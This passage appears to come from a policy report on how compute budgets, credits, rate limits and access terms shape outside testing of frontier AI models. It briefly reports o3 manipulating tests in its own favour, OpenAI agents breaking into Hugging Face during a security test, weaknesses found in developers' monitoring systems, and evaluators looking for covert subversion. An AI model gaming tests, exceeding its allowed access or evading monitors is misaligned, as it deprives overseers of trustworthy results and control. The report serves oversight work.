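Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the tested preview, and The Decoder reported that it scored 41% at low compute and 53% at medium. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three-quarters of ARC Prize's public training puzzles. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) fairly objects that the preview's 88% isn't comparable with scores from entrants on small budgets, but it also says adjusting for compute lowers OpenAI's score to 53%. That appears to be the released model's score. The preview scored 75.7%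 within the leaderboard's limit, so compute can't explain the whole drop from 88% to 53%.

### ARC Prize's limit today

As of November 2026, ARC Prize's testing policy still limits each run to $10,000. ARC Prize scores a single run instead of averaging several, and it calculates costs from public retail prices, regardless of the provider's own costs. It accepts API credits from AI companies and says it discloses them.

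ARC Prize has reported runs that cost well over its $10,000 limit. Its post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 12 runs from September 2026 on its third benchmark, a set of unfamiliar games. The runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, and about $358,500 in total. The post doesn't say who paid or why the limit didn't apply. A few days later, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still said that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run.

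Because a full test costs tens of thousands of dollars, ARC Prize does stop an agent in these runs if it takes more than five times as many actions on a level as the median person. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the effect on scores negligible, since the scoring formula gives very little credit for solutions that take that many actions.

The set-up affected Astra's score more than the amount spent. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, where the model chooses which notes to carry forward, Astra's best score was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098. With OpenAI's own features for preserving its reasoning and compacting its history, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. A developer knows how its model works best, and that knowledge can raise a score more than a larger budget would.

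### FrontierMath Erdős at $20,000 and at $220,000

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a test of 68 mathematical conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved the month before (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. It gets one attempt, which ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours.

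Epoch ran five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software applied the $300 limit using those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. They acknowledge that the software showed Astra the wrong remaining budget during its attempts, which may have affected how it paced its work.

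Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of the official run at roughly $20,000, which is what 68 attempts at $300 each would cost. At Astra's real prices, the run must have used about $37,000 worth of tokens.

Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. Across all its attempts, including the official ones, Astra solved five problems:

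| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so a tester who kept repeating the official test might never have found them. A single attempt with a higher limit could easily have missed them too, since two out of three attempts at problems 548 and 571 failed.

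All the attempts used over $220,000 of compute, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution at the official limit. Some of the extra money went on solving the same problems again, and much of it went on 172 failed attempts at 56 other problems. That is only about three attempts per problem, too few to rule out even a 50% chance of success on each attempt.

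Epoch AI ran the extra attempts itself, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), but neither the paper nor the announcement says who paid. Epoch calculates spending from list prices, so the $220,000 is the value of the tokens at those prices and may not be what anyone paid. Epoch also had access to a model that ordinary customers couldn't buy. If Epoch paid the full price, the attempts used more than a third of the $600,000 compute grant it received in July.

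The case therefore compares a small and a large budget used by an outside tester. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a later release of more than 700 proofs from OpenAI. But OpenAI wasn't working within Epoch's limits, so its solutions may reflect a better model as well as more money.

### Where outsiders can keep up

Outside evaluators aren't always at a disadvantage. The table compares three tests on GPT-6 Astra, using prices from earlier sections, the two serving-cost ratios above, and an assumed list price of $145 per attempt at a hacking task.

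| Test | List price | At OpenAI's ratio | At Anthropic's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 science questions, asked once | $505 | $310 | $74 |
| 71 hacking tasks, 5 attempts each | $51,500 | $31,600 | $7,500 |
| 71 hacking tasks, 20 attempts each | $205,900 | $126,400 | $30,100 |

On the science questions, the developer saves at most about $430. A university group with $5,000 could ask every question nearly 20 times at the batch price, and a developer that asked each one a thousand times would learn little more about the model's average score. But 20 attempts at each hacking task cost more than the monthly spending cap on OpenAI's top tier.

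A good method can also make up for a smaller budget. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes an outsider's system that scored 72.9% on ARC Prize's second set of puzzles, at $38.99 a task. The next-best entry at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at $15.72 a task. The outsider's system might have been cheaper with a more reliable API. In a separate run on the public puzzles, 84% of its 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. That run cost $19.69 a task, and the paper suggests that retries after similar failures explain the higher cost of the official run. A developer can give its own testers priority on its machines.

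Some outsiders avoid list prices by using subscriptions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) ran a series of agent tests on ARC-AGI-3 games with nine ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, which cost $1,800 in total. It estimates that four or five would have been enough to test an agent on 25 games within the weekly allowances. The $1,800 is about a tenth of the cost of the cheapest of ARC Prize's Astra runs, though the two aren't directly comparable because the agents and games were different.

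These approaches don't help enough when each attempt is very long and the tester needs many attempts. Astra's most expensive solution to an Erdős problem cost $1,384 and took 84 hours. Giving Astra 20 attempts of that size at each of the 68 problems would cost up to $1.9 million at list price, which would take more than nine months to spend under the top tier's cap. Anthropic spends that much on training, research and internal use in less than an hour and a half.

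## What do credits, raised limits and early access change?

Few outside evaluators can spend $1.9 million on one test, so those who need many long attempts usually have to ask the developer for better terms. Each kind of elevated access changes a different part of the first section's formula, where B is the budget, S is the monthly spend cap, R is the rate limit and T is the time available.

| Kind of access | What it changes | What can still stop the tester |
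|---|---|---|
| Research credits | adds to B | everything, since the grants are small |
| Custom tier or raised limits | raises S and R | the bill |
| Free access before release | removes the bill and the spend cap | the rate limit and a short T |
| Embedded assessment | removes some or all of the bill and lengthens T | whatever the agreement leaves out |

### Research credits

OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits through its Researcher Access Program, and Anthropic normally gives $1,000 through a similar scheme. That pays for six long attempts on GPT-6 Astra, at $145 each, or ten on GPT-6.2 Astra, at $98 each. If every attempt fails, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 39% after six attempts, or 26% after ten.

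A grant covers much more testing when the questions are short. A batch of 1,000 science questions costs about $250 on GPT-6 Astra, so one grant nearly covers four batches.

OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants get their credits four to six weeks after the review ends. A researcher who applied when GPT-6 Astra came out in early September could therefore have waited until November, the month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The credits work only on public models and expire after a year. A researcher who runs out of credits or moves to another university has to apply again.

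A grant of API credits doesn't raise the rate limit. OpenAI tells grantees whose research is "hindered by rate limits" to request an increase separately, and those with free accounts must first register a payment card. If OpenAI applies the free accounts' $100 monthly cap to donated credits, a grantee without a registered card couldn't pay for one $145 attempt in a month.

(The programme may have closed. *OpenAI for Startups*, a third-party tracker of credit offers, listed it in September 2026 as no longer available, but OpenAI's own page still described it in August. The tracker may only mean that startups can't use it.)

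Anthropic decides on credit applications faster, on the first Monday of each month. According to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the credits are only for AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority, and they exceed $1,000 only in rare cases. Grantees get no access to unreleased models. They also get no exemption from the usage policy, so jailbreak research can trigger Anthropic's enforcement procedures. Anthropic suggests that researchers who already work closely with one of its employees ask that person to seek an exemption, and that others apply to its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding jailbreaks.

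Anthropic has offered more to scientists who use Claude as a tool. UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) lists a maximum grant of $20,000, enough for 137 attempts at $145 each.

Anthropic says it gets thousands of applications for its safety credits each month and has to keep the programme sustainable. The tokens would cost it little. Grants of $1,000 to another thousand researchers would have a face value of $1 million, but serving them would cost about $150,000, based on the ratio in Anthropic's prospectus of 15 cents in serving costs per dollar of revenue. The company spends that much on training, research and internal work in less than seven minutes. The cost would be higher if the grants used machines that paying customers were waiting for, and reviewing the applications would still take staff time.

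### Higher limits at the same price

Customers who have money but can't spend it fast enough need a higher spending cap or rate limit. Anthropic's customers can request either in its online console, or through its support staff if the need is urgent.

A non-profit with a $50,000 grant would need more than four years to spend it on Anthropic's Build tier, which has a cap of $1,000 a month. If Anthropic moved it to the top standard tier, it could spend the whole grant in a month. At $145 per attempt, the grant would pay for 344 attempts on either tier. A university group with only $1,000 would gain nothing from the move, because it could already spend that in a month on the Build tier.

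Higher limits also don't reserve computing capacity. Anthropic describes its limits as maximum allowed usage, "not guaranteed minimums", so a tester may still get less than the limit allows.

### Free access before release

Developers also let some testers use models before the public can. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had tested early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. Google gave outside groups several weeks with an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, let them turn its safety filters down or off, and paid them for their time.

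When tokens are free, only the formula's rate term still applies, and T can be very short. In 2024 METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1-preview. METR's agents kept failing for reasons it thought it could fix, and a few changes to the scaffold substantially raised their performance. When the time ran out, METR couldn't confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do.

METR also had relatively little time with o3 in April 2025 and expected "more elicitation effort" to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

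Ten days can be too short even for a standard test. Five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, at 50 million tokens an attempt, would use 17.75 billion tokens. OpenAI's lowest paid tier currently allows a million tokens a minute, so the test would take more than 12 days. The top tier allows 40 million a minute, enough to use the same number of tokens in less than eight hours.

A higher rate limit helps less with elicitation, because each round of fixes has to wait for the previous attempts to finish. If one attempt takes five and a half hours, as in the earlier example with a million output tokens, the tester can complete one or two rounds a day. Running more attempts at once may reveal more faults in each round, but the next round can't begin until someone has fixed them. In ten days the tester gets perhaps 15 rounds, and the attempts that count toward the final result have to fit into the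 same ten days.

METR no longer ties all its testing to release dates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release something. It still tests individual models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

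It is harder to tell how much rate limits reduce this kind of testing. The API errors that METR's staff had grown used to might each cause a few seconds' delay or ruin an attempt that had been running for hours, and METR's account doesn't show which is more common.

The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident ran short of time. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the researchers two days at its offices and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. More free tokens would have let them run more of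 that analysis, but they would still have had only six days to check it.

### What METR accepts from developers

METR uses the free tokens it gets from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It doesn't charge for risk assessments, and it has stopped taking donations from employees of leading AI companies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to such donations within limits. She listed them among its conflicting incentives, along with free access to models. She also wrote that several companies gave METR continuing access even when it wasn't testing anything for them.

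These arrangements used to be informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that companies had given it non-public access and compute credits, but that it had no formal agreements or access commitments.

METR could now afford to buy many of its own tokens. It reports on its *Updates* page that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI's top tier limits spending to $200,000 a month, or $2.4 million a year, which is about 3% of that sum and buys roughly 16,500 attempts at $145 each. If OpenAI stopped giving METR free tokens, METR could still test OpenAI's public models on a large scale, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model.

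METR's list of its own work shows how much it relies on that access. *Featured Research* lists 22 evaluations, reviews and investigations under risk assessment, and labels 19 of them as partnerships. The other three had no company involvement, and all dealt with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anyone with enough computing power can run those models without asking the developer.

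### Government testers

Government institutes also depend on developers for access to unreleased models. In its survey answers, OpenAI listed the US and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside testers it had worked with.

Tokens would take up a small share of the British institute's budget even if it paid list price. Running its hacking suite on 20 models as expensive as GPT-6 Astra, with five attempts at each task, would cost about $1 million, and its budget is £66 million a year. The American centre would find this harder to afford, because the same runs would take a tenth of its $10 million budget. If the institutes get free tokens, as METR does, they avoid this cost.

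If the British institute did lose access to new models for 17 days in September 2026, T was zero for that time, and a larger budget or a higher rate limit wouldn't have helped.

The British institute also pays for testing by others and is one of METR's funders. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

### Evaluators inside the companies

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to match that commitment with "employee-like access".

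These embedded evaluators address a weakness of pre-release testing that more tokens can't fix. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before launch couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models a company is already using internally. And many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

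On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators. METR will publish its risk assessments.

METR has six people at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

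OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, in training, in tests and in internal use.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and plans a second assessment of the systems that monitor models.
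- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies how models work internally, will monitor training runs and help to debug them. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI hasn't put a figure in tokens or dollars on any of the compute promises quoted so far, so the allowances could be large or small. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment and that OpenAI will "cover the cost of compute". OpenAI promised Apollo Research "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will set its own priorities within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements".

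The length of access makes a big difference even at a low rate. This table assumes attempts of 50 million tokens at a million tokens a minute, which may be far from the rates the assessors get:

| Length of access | Attempts | Value at $145 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days (METR with o1-preview) | 288 | $42,000 |
| 6 weeks (Transluce) | 1,209 | $175,000 |
| 4 months (Apollo Research) | 3,456 | $501,000 |

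Embedded evaluators also have more to test. OpenAI is giving Apollo Research several models and training checkpoints. If 3,456 attempts were split across ten checkpoints and a suite as large as the British institute's 71 hacking tasks, each checkpoint would get fewer than five attempts per task.

Apollo Research is also looking for behaviour that may be very rare. If it saw no subversion in 3,456 independent attempts, the 3/n rule would put the true rate below about 0.09%. A company whose staff ran 100,000 similar tasks could still see nearly 90 cases. Records of how models behaved in training and internal use may therefore be more useful to the evaluators than extra attempts, since OpenAI has already paid for those tokens and the sample is probably much larger than any outsider could generate.

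Who pays for the evaluators' own time varies. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

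Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators get too few resources or too little access, or if their findings don't affect the company's decisions.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Much of the criticism in November was about access to people and documents, not compute. METR had proposed that evaluators ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

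Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal messages. Apollo Research's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

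OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce has agreed with OpenAI to attempt a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Judging by the published terms, he seems right. The terms could still work well for the narrower questions the assessors have taken on.

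### Dependence on the company under test

A company that gives an evaluator free access can also take it away. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between the two. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes an invented evaluator who fears that an unfavourable report will lose him both a job offer and his next invitation. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard can't deal with this pressure, because it comes from access the evaluator hopes to get in future.

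If evaluators paid for their own tokens, they would no longer be accepting a gift, but the developer would still decide whether they could test its next unreleased model. METR's refusal of company money likewise removes one reason to please a developer but leaves a stronger one, the need for access to unreleased models.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators can criticise a company and keep their access. METR reported in 2025 that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and OpenAI continued to give METR access to models. In 2026, METR found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring systems during three-week exercises, and both companies have since agreed to have METR staff work inside them. But readers see only the published reports and can't tell what evaluators softened or left out. Both companies were also under heavy public pressure by autumn 2026,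 and might be less tolerant of criticism if that pressure eased.

Developers also control part of what evaluators may publish. METR's report on early 2026 could disclose a participating company's non-public information only with that company's approval. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Transluce could therefore use free tokens to discover something important about an unreleased model and be unable to tell the public. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

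OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently.

The evaluators' main reply is that they have the right to disclose the restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. If either evaluator runs short of compute, readers should find out, whereas most published benchmark results don't include this information.

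Disclosure works less well if employees are afraid to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them for communicating with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

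### Testers without an arrangement

A few organisations get months of access inside a company, while most other researchers can apply for $1,000 in credits. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number" of testing partnerships. Academic groups can't buy a partnership, and may not know what terms the partners get. METR, for example, protects information about its non-public access and relationships with developers, which it sorts into six levels of confidentiality, according to *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026).

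Developers have good reasons to keep the number of partners small, because each one needs support from their engineers and every extra person with access makes a leak more likely. But keeping the number small favours groups that already have contacts at the company. Anthropic's exemption from its usage policy also favours such groups, because an applicant needs an Anthropic employee as a sponsor.

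Outsiders also risk losing the access they pay for. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offers comprehensive protection to outside researchers. A safety researcher whose account OpenAI has suspended can appeal through the company's help centre, but OpenAI hears the appeal itself. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) proposed an independently mediated programme, which would give someone other than the developer a say in who gets access.

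## Must developers give outside testers enough compute, and who should pay?

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice promise outside evaluators an "adequate" compute budget, but the code doesn't specify how much is adequate. The American laws passed in 2026 mostly cover who may audit a developer and how often.

### What the EU code promises

Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may comply with the Act in other ways. The promises therefore bind only the companies that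 sign the code.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets different terms for testing before and after release. Before release, a signatory must normally have independent outsiders test the model and give them resources on the same terms as its own evaluation teams. These resources include "adequate compute budgets" that allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and engineering support for fixing bugs that would make the model look less capable than it is.

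The code gives at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as an example of an appropriate length of time for most risks and methods, but doesn't set it as a fixed minimum. METR had ten days with o1-preview.

The compute clause appears in an appendix about evaluation teams in general, and the next appendix extends it to outside evaluators by cross-reference. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also applies the clause to them, listing compute budgets among the resources that signatories will give external evaluators.

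A signatory doesn't need outside testers if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. It is also excused if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. A signatory that offers too little compute might have trouble finding an evaluator, but it would then have to count the missing test as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough.

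Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" after release to the most capable version of the model on the market, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Signatories choose the evaluators using criteria they publish. "Free" presumably means that evaluators don't pay for tokens, but this passage mentions neither a compute budget nor a rate limit. A company could claim that a $1,000 credit, enough for six long attempts on GPT-6 Astra, is adequate.

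### How much compute is adequate?

The code's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate". The table shows how far apart two reasonable readings of "adequate" could be for the British institute's suite of 71 hacking tasks, assuming as before that each attempt uses 50 million tokens and costs $145. The third column gives the highest success rate that a tester couldn't rule out with 95% confidence if every attempt at a task failed.

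| Attempts per task | List price | Success rate still possible | Tokens per minute needed to finish in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,300 | 95% | 90,000 |
| 5 | $51,500 | 45% | 440,000 |
| 20 | $205,900 | 14% | 1.8 million |
| 100 | $1,029,500 | 3% | 8.8 million |

The last column assumes tests run day and night for all four weeks. But the code's 20 days also have to cover designing and fixing the tests and analysing the results, so the real rate would need to be higher.

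Other parts of the code make the lowest readings of "adequate" hard to defend. Evaluators must use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model, and the code lists compute and rate limits among the things they can adjust. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The code also suggests using large enough samples and repeated runs to show that a test is rigorous. An evaluator could reasonably argue that one attempt per task isn't adequate when attackers could make hundreds.

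The code's rules on protecting models from theft do give a budget for one kind of attacker, a group of about ten professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The code doesn't apply this figure to compute for testing, but a tenth of it would pay for nearly 700 long attempts on GPT-6 Astra, even at one dollar to the euro.

Signatories must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, what resources they gave their own teams and outside evaluators, or the evaluators can report this themselves. The AI Office can then compare the two and ask why one group got much less. The public may not be able to make this comparison, because the published summary only has to describe the risk results and safety measures at a high level.

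### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission has stronger rights than an ordinary evaluator. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets it test a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and it can request access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

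*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the European Commission specify the throughput it needs when it requests access. This throughput corresponds to the rate limit R in the first section's formula. The provider must also ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A monthly spend cap that stopped a test halfway would probably break this rule. The access can include everything the provider's own employees have, and the Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's tests.

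The regulation doesn't say who pays for the tokens. Suppose the Commission asked for 40 million tokens a minute, the current limit on OpenAI's top tier. At $2.90 per million tokens, the average price in the $145 attempt, an hour of testing at that rate would cost about $7,000. The provider might bill the Commission for this, and the Commission might argue that the charge is one of the "other constraints".

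When appointing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The agreements that METR and Apollo Research made to work inside OpenAI would probably count, even if no fee is involved. The Commission could still appoint them, but the evaluators with the most experience of unreleased models may have the most to explain about their contracts with providers.

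### American laws

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The audits start in 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). The quoted requirement doesn't mention compute or query volume. An auditor could check much of a developer's compliance from documents, without running the model many times.

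California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate independent verification organisations to check AI systems against set requirements. These organisations must show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues describe no requirement in either law that developers provide testers with compute. They also point out that SB 813 doesn't require developers to have their systems evaluated, so an organisation could be designated and still have no model to test.

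A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require licensed organisations to assess large developers every six months. Budgets would then matter more, because the evaluator would have to pay for elicitation twice a year.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for outside auditors but is voluntary, so it gives the auditors no enforceable right to compute.

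### Voluntary standards and proposals

Developers have made few firm commitments of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate". Charnock and colleagues quote similar wording from developers' safety policies, such as OpenAI's promise to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Neither phrase commits a company to a particular amount of testing.

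Evaluators have begun to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, and has also outlined minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If a developer refuses a request for more information, it should give the evaluator a specific reason.

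An equal-access rule for compute would not go out of date as models and prices change, as a fixed token budget soon would. But it guarantees outside testers only as much testing as the company does itself, so if the internal team makes four attempts at each task, they would be entitled to four.

Evaluators also need permission to run the model. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, the outside researchers couldn't query the model involved, so a larger token allowance wouldn't have let them reproduce its behavior.

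*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends that when several countries run joint tests, each participant get compute and model access directly, on written terms that last several years. In a joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya got access through the exercise itself, and the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A participant that loses access when the exercise ends can't check whether a surprising result repeats or test the next model.

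Some researchers have proposed AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit at AAL-1 to continuous checks at AAL-4 that are designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Continuous checks would need a steady supply of tokens, which a one-off grant can't provide.

### Should the developer pay?

One argument for making developers pay is that they can supply tokens more cheaply than anyone else, because they pay only what it costs to run the model. They also profit from the models whose risks the tests examine, and evaluators can't buy access to an unreleased model from anyone else. The EU code's call for free access after release also puts the cost on developers.

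The main objection is that a company can reduce its support for an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Written multi-year terms would make this harder, but the company could still offer too little at the start, so it matters who decides how much support is adequate.

Free tokens also differ from a fee because they can be used only to run models. A fee can pay salaries, so an evaluator that loses one may go out of business. The EU code requires an independent evaluator to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. It doesn't specify whether free tokens create such dependence, but an evaluator that couldn't operate without them would be hard to call independent under this definition.

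### A fund paid for by developers

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this contribution at $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. Assessors who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period.

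Koivula and Tlaie base their argument on financial auditing. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud. They cite research that such incentives bias auditors towards findings that suit management. If a fund pays the assessor, the assessor can criticise a company without losing it as a client. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate who pays from who evaluates, without placing the cost on taxpayers.

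A fund that bought tokens as an ordinary customer would need more than four years to spend $10 million at OpenAI, whose top tier caps spending at $2.4 million a year. The fund would also return the developers' money to them by paying a large markup on tokens. If it could buy tokens at Anthropic's serving cost of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, $10 million would pay for tokens with a list price of about $67 million.

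A fund also doesn't oblige a developer to give assessors access to an unreleased model. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, which would give the industry influence over the fund from the start unless the fund's rules prevented that. Rotating assessors also has a drawback, since each new assessor has to learn how to get the best performance from the company's models.

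### Should the state pay?

Tests that protect the public are a natural use of public money, and a government agency doesn't depend on a developer for its income. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a publicly funded testing programme. NIST provides the test environment, the scoring, and test data that developers haven't seen, so they can't train on the answers (NIST, 2026). But developers can decline to take part.

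Scale AI, a company that tests models for other developers, has argued that government testing infrastructure would be "costly and time-consuming" to build and probably couldn't meet demand. Scale AI has an obvious interest in private testing, and the UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a large testing team. But few governments spend as much as Britain does, and even state evaluators have to choose what to leave out. The UK institute describes guidance from its French counterpart on what to prioritise when time, compute and access are limited.

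Public funding also brings political pressure. A government could favour tests of the risks it cares about, or be lenient with a company it wants to succeed. Kalkar and colleagues list political and ideological conflicts among the problems that need more research.

### Should evaluators pay list price?

An evaluator who pays like any other customer doesn't need the developer's goodwill or permission to test a public model. The developer may not know a test is taking place, so it can't easily give the evaluator better service than the public gets. Other researchers can buy the same access to check the result.

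The cost rules out many of the tests in this report, and Koivula and Tlaie call the philanthropy that has supported evaluators unpredictable and insufficient. Donors might also dislike that, at Anthropic's margin, about 85 cents of every dollar they spent on tokens would be gross profit for the company being tested.

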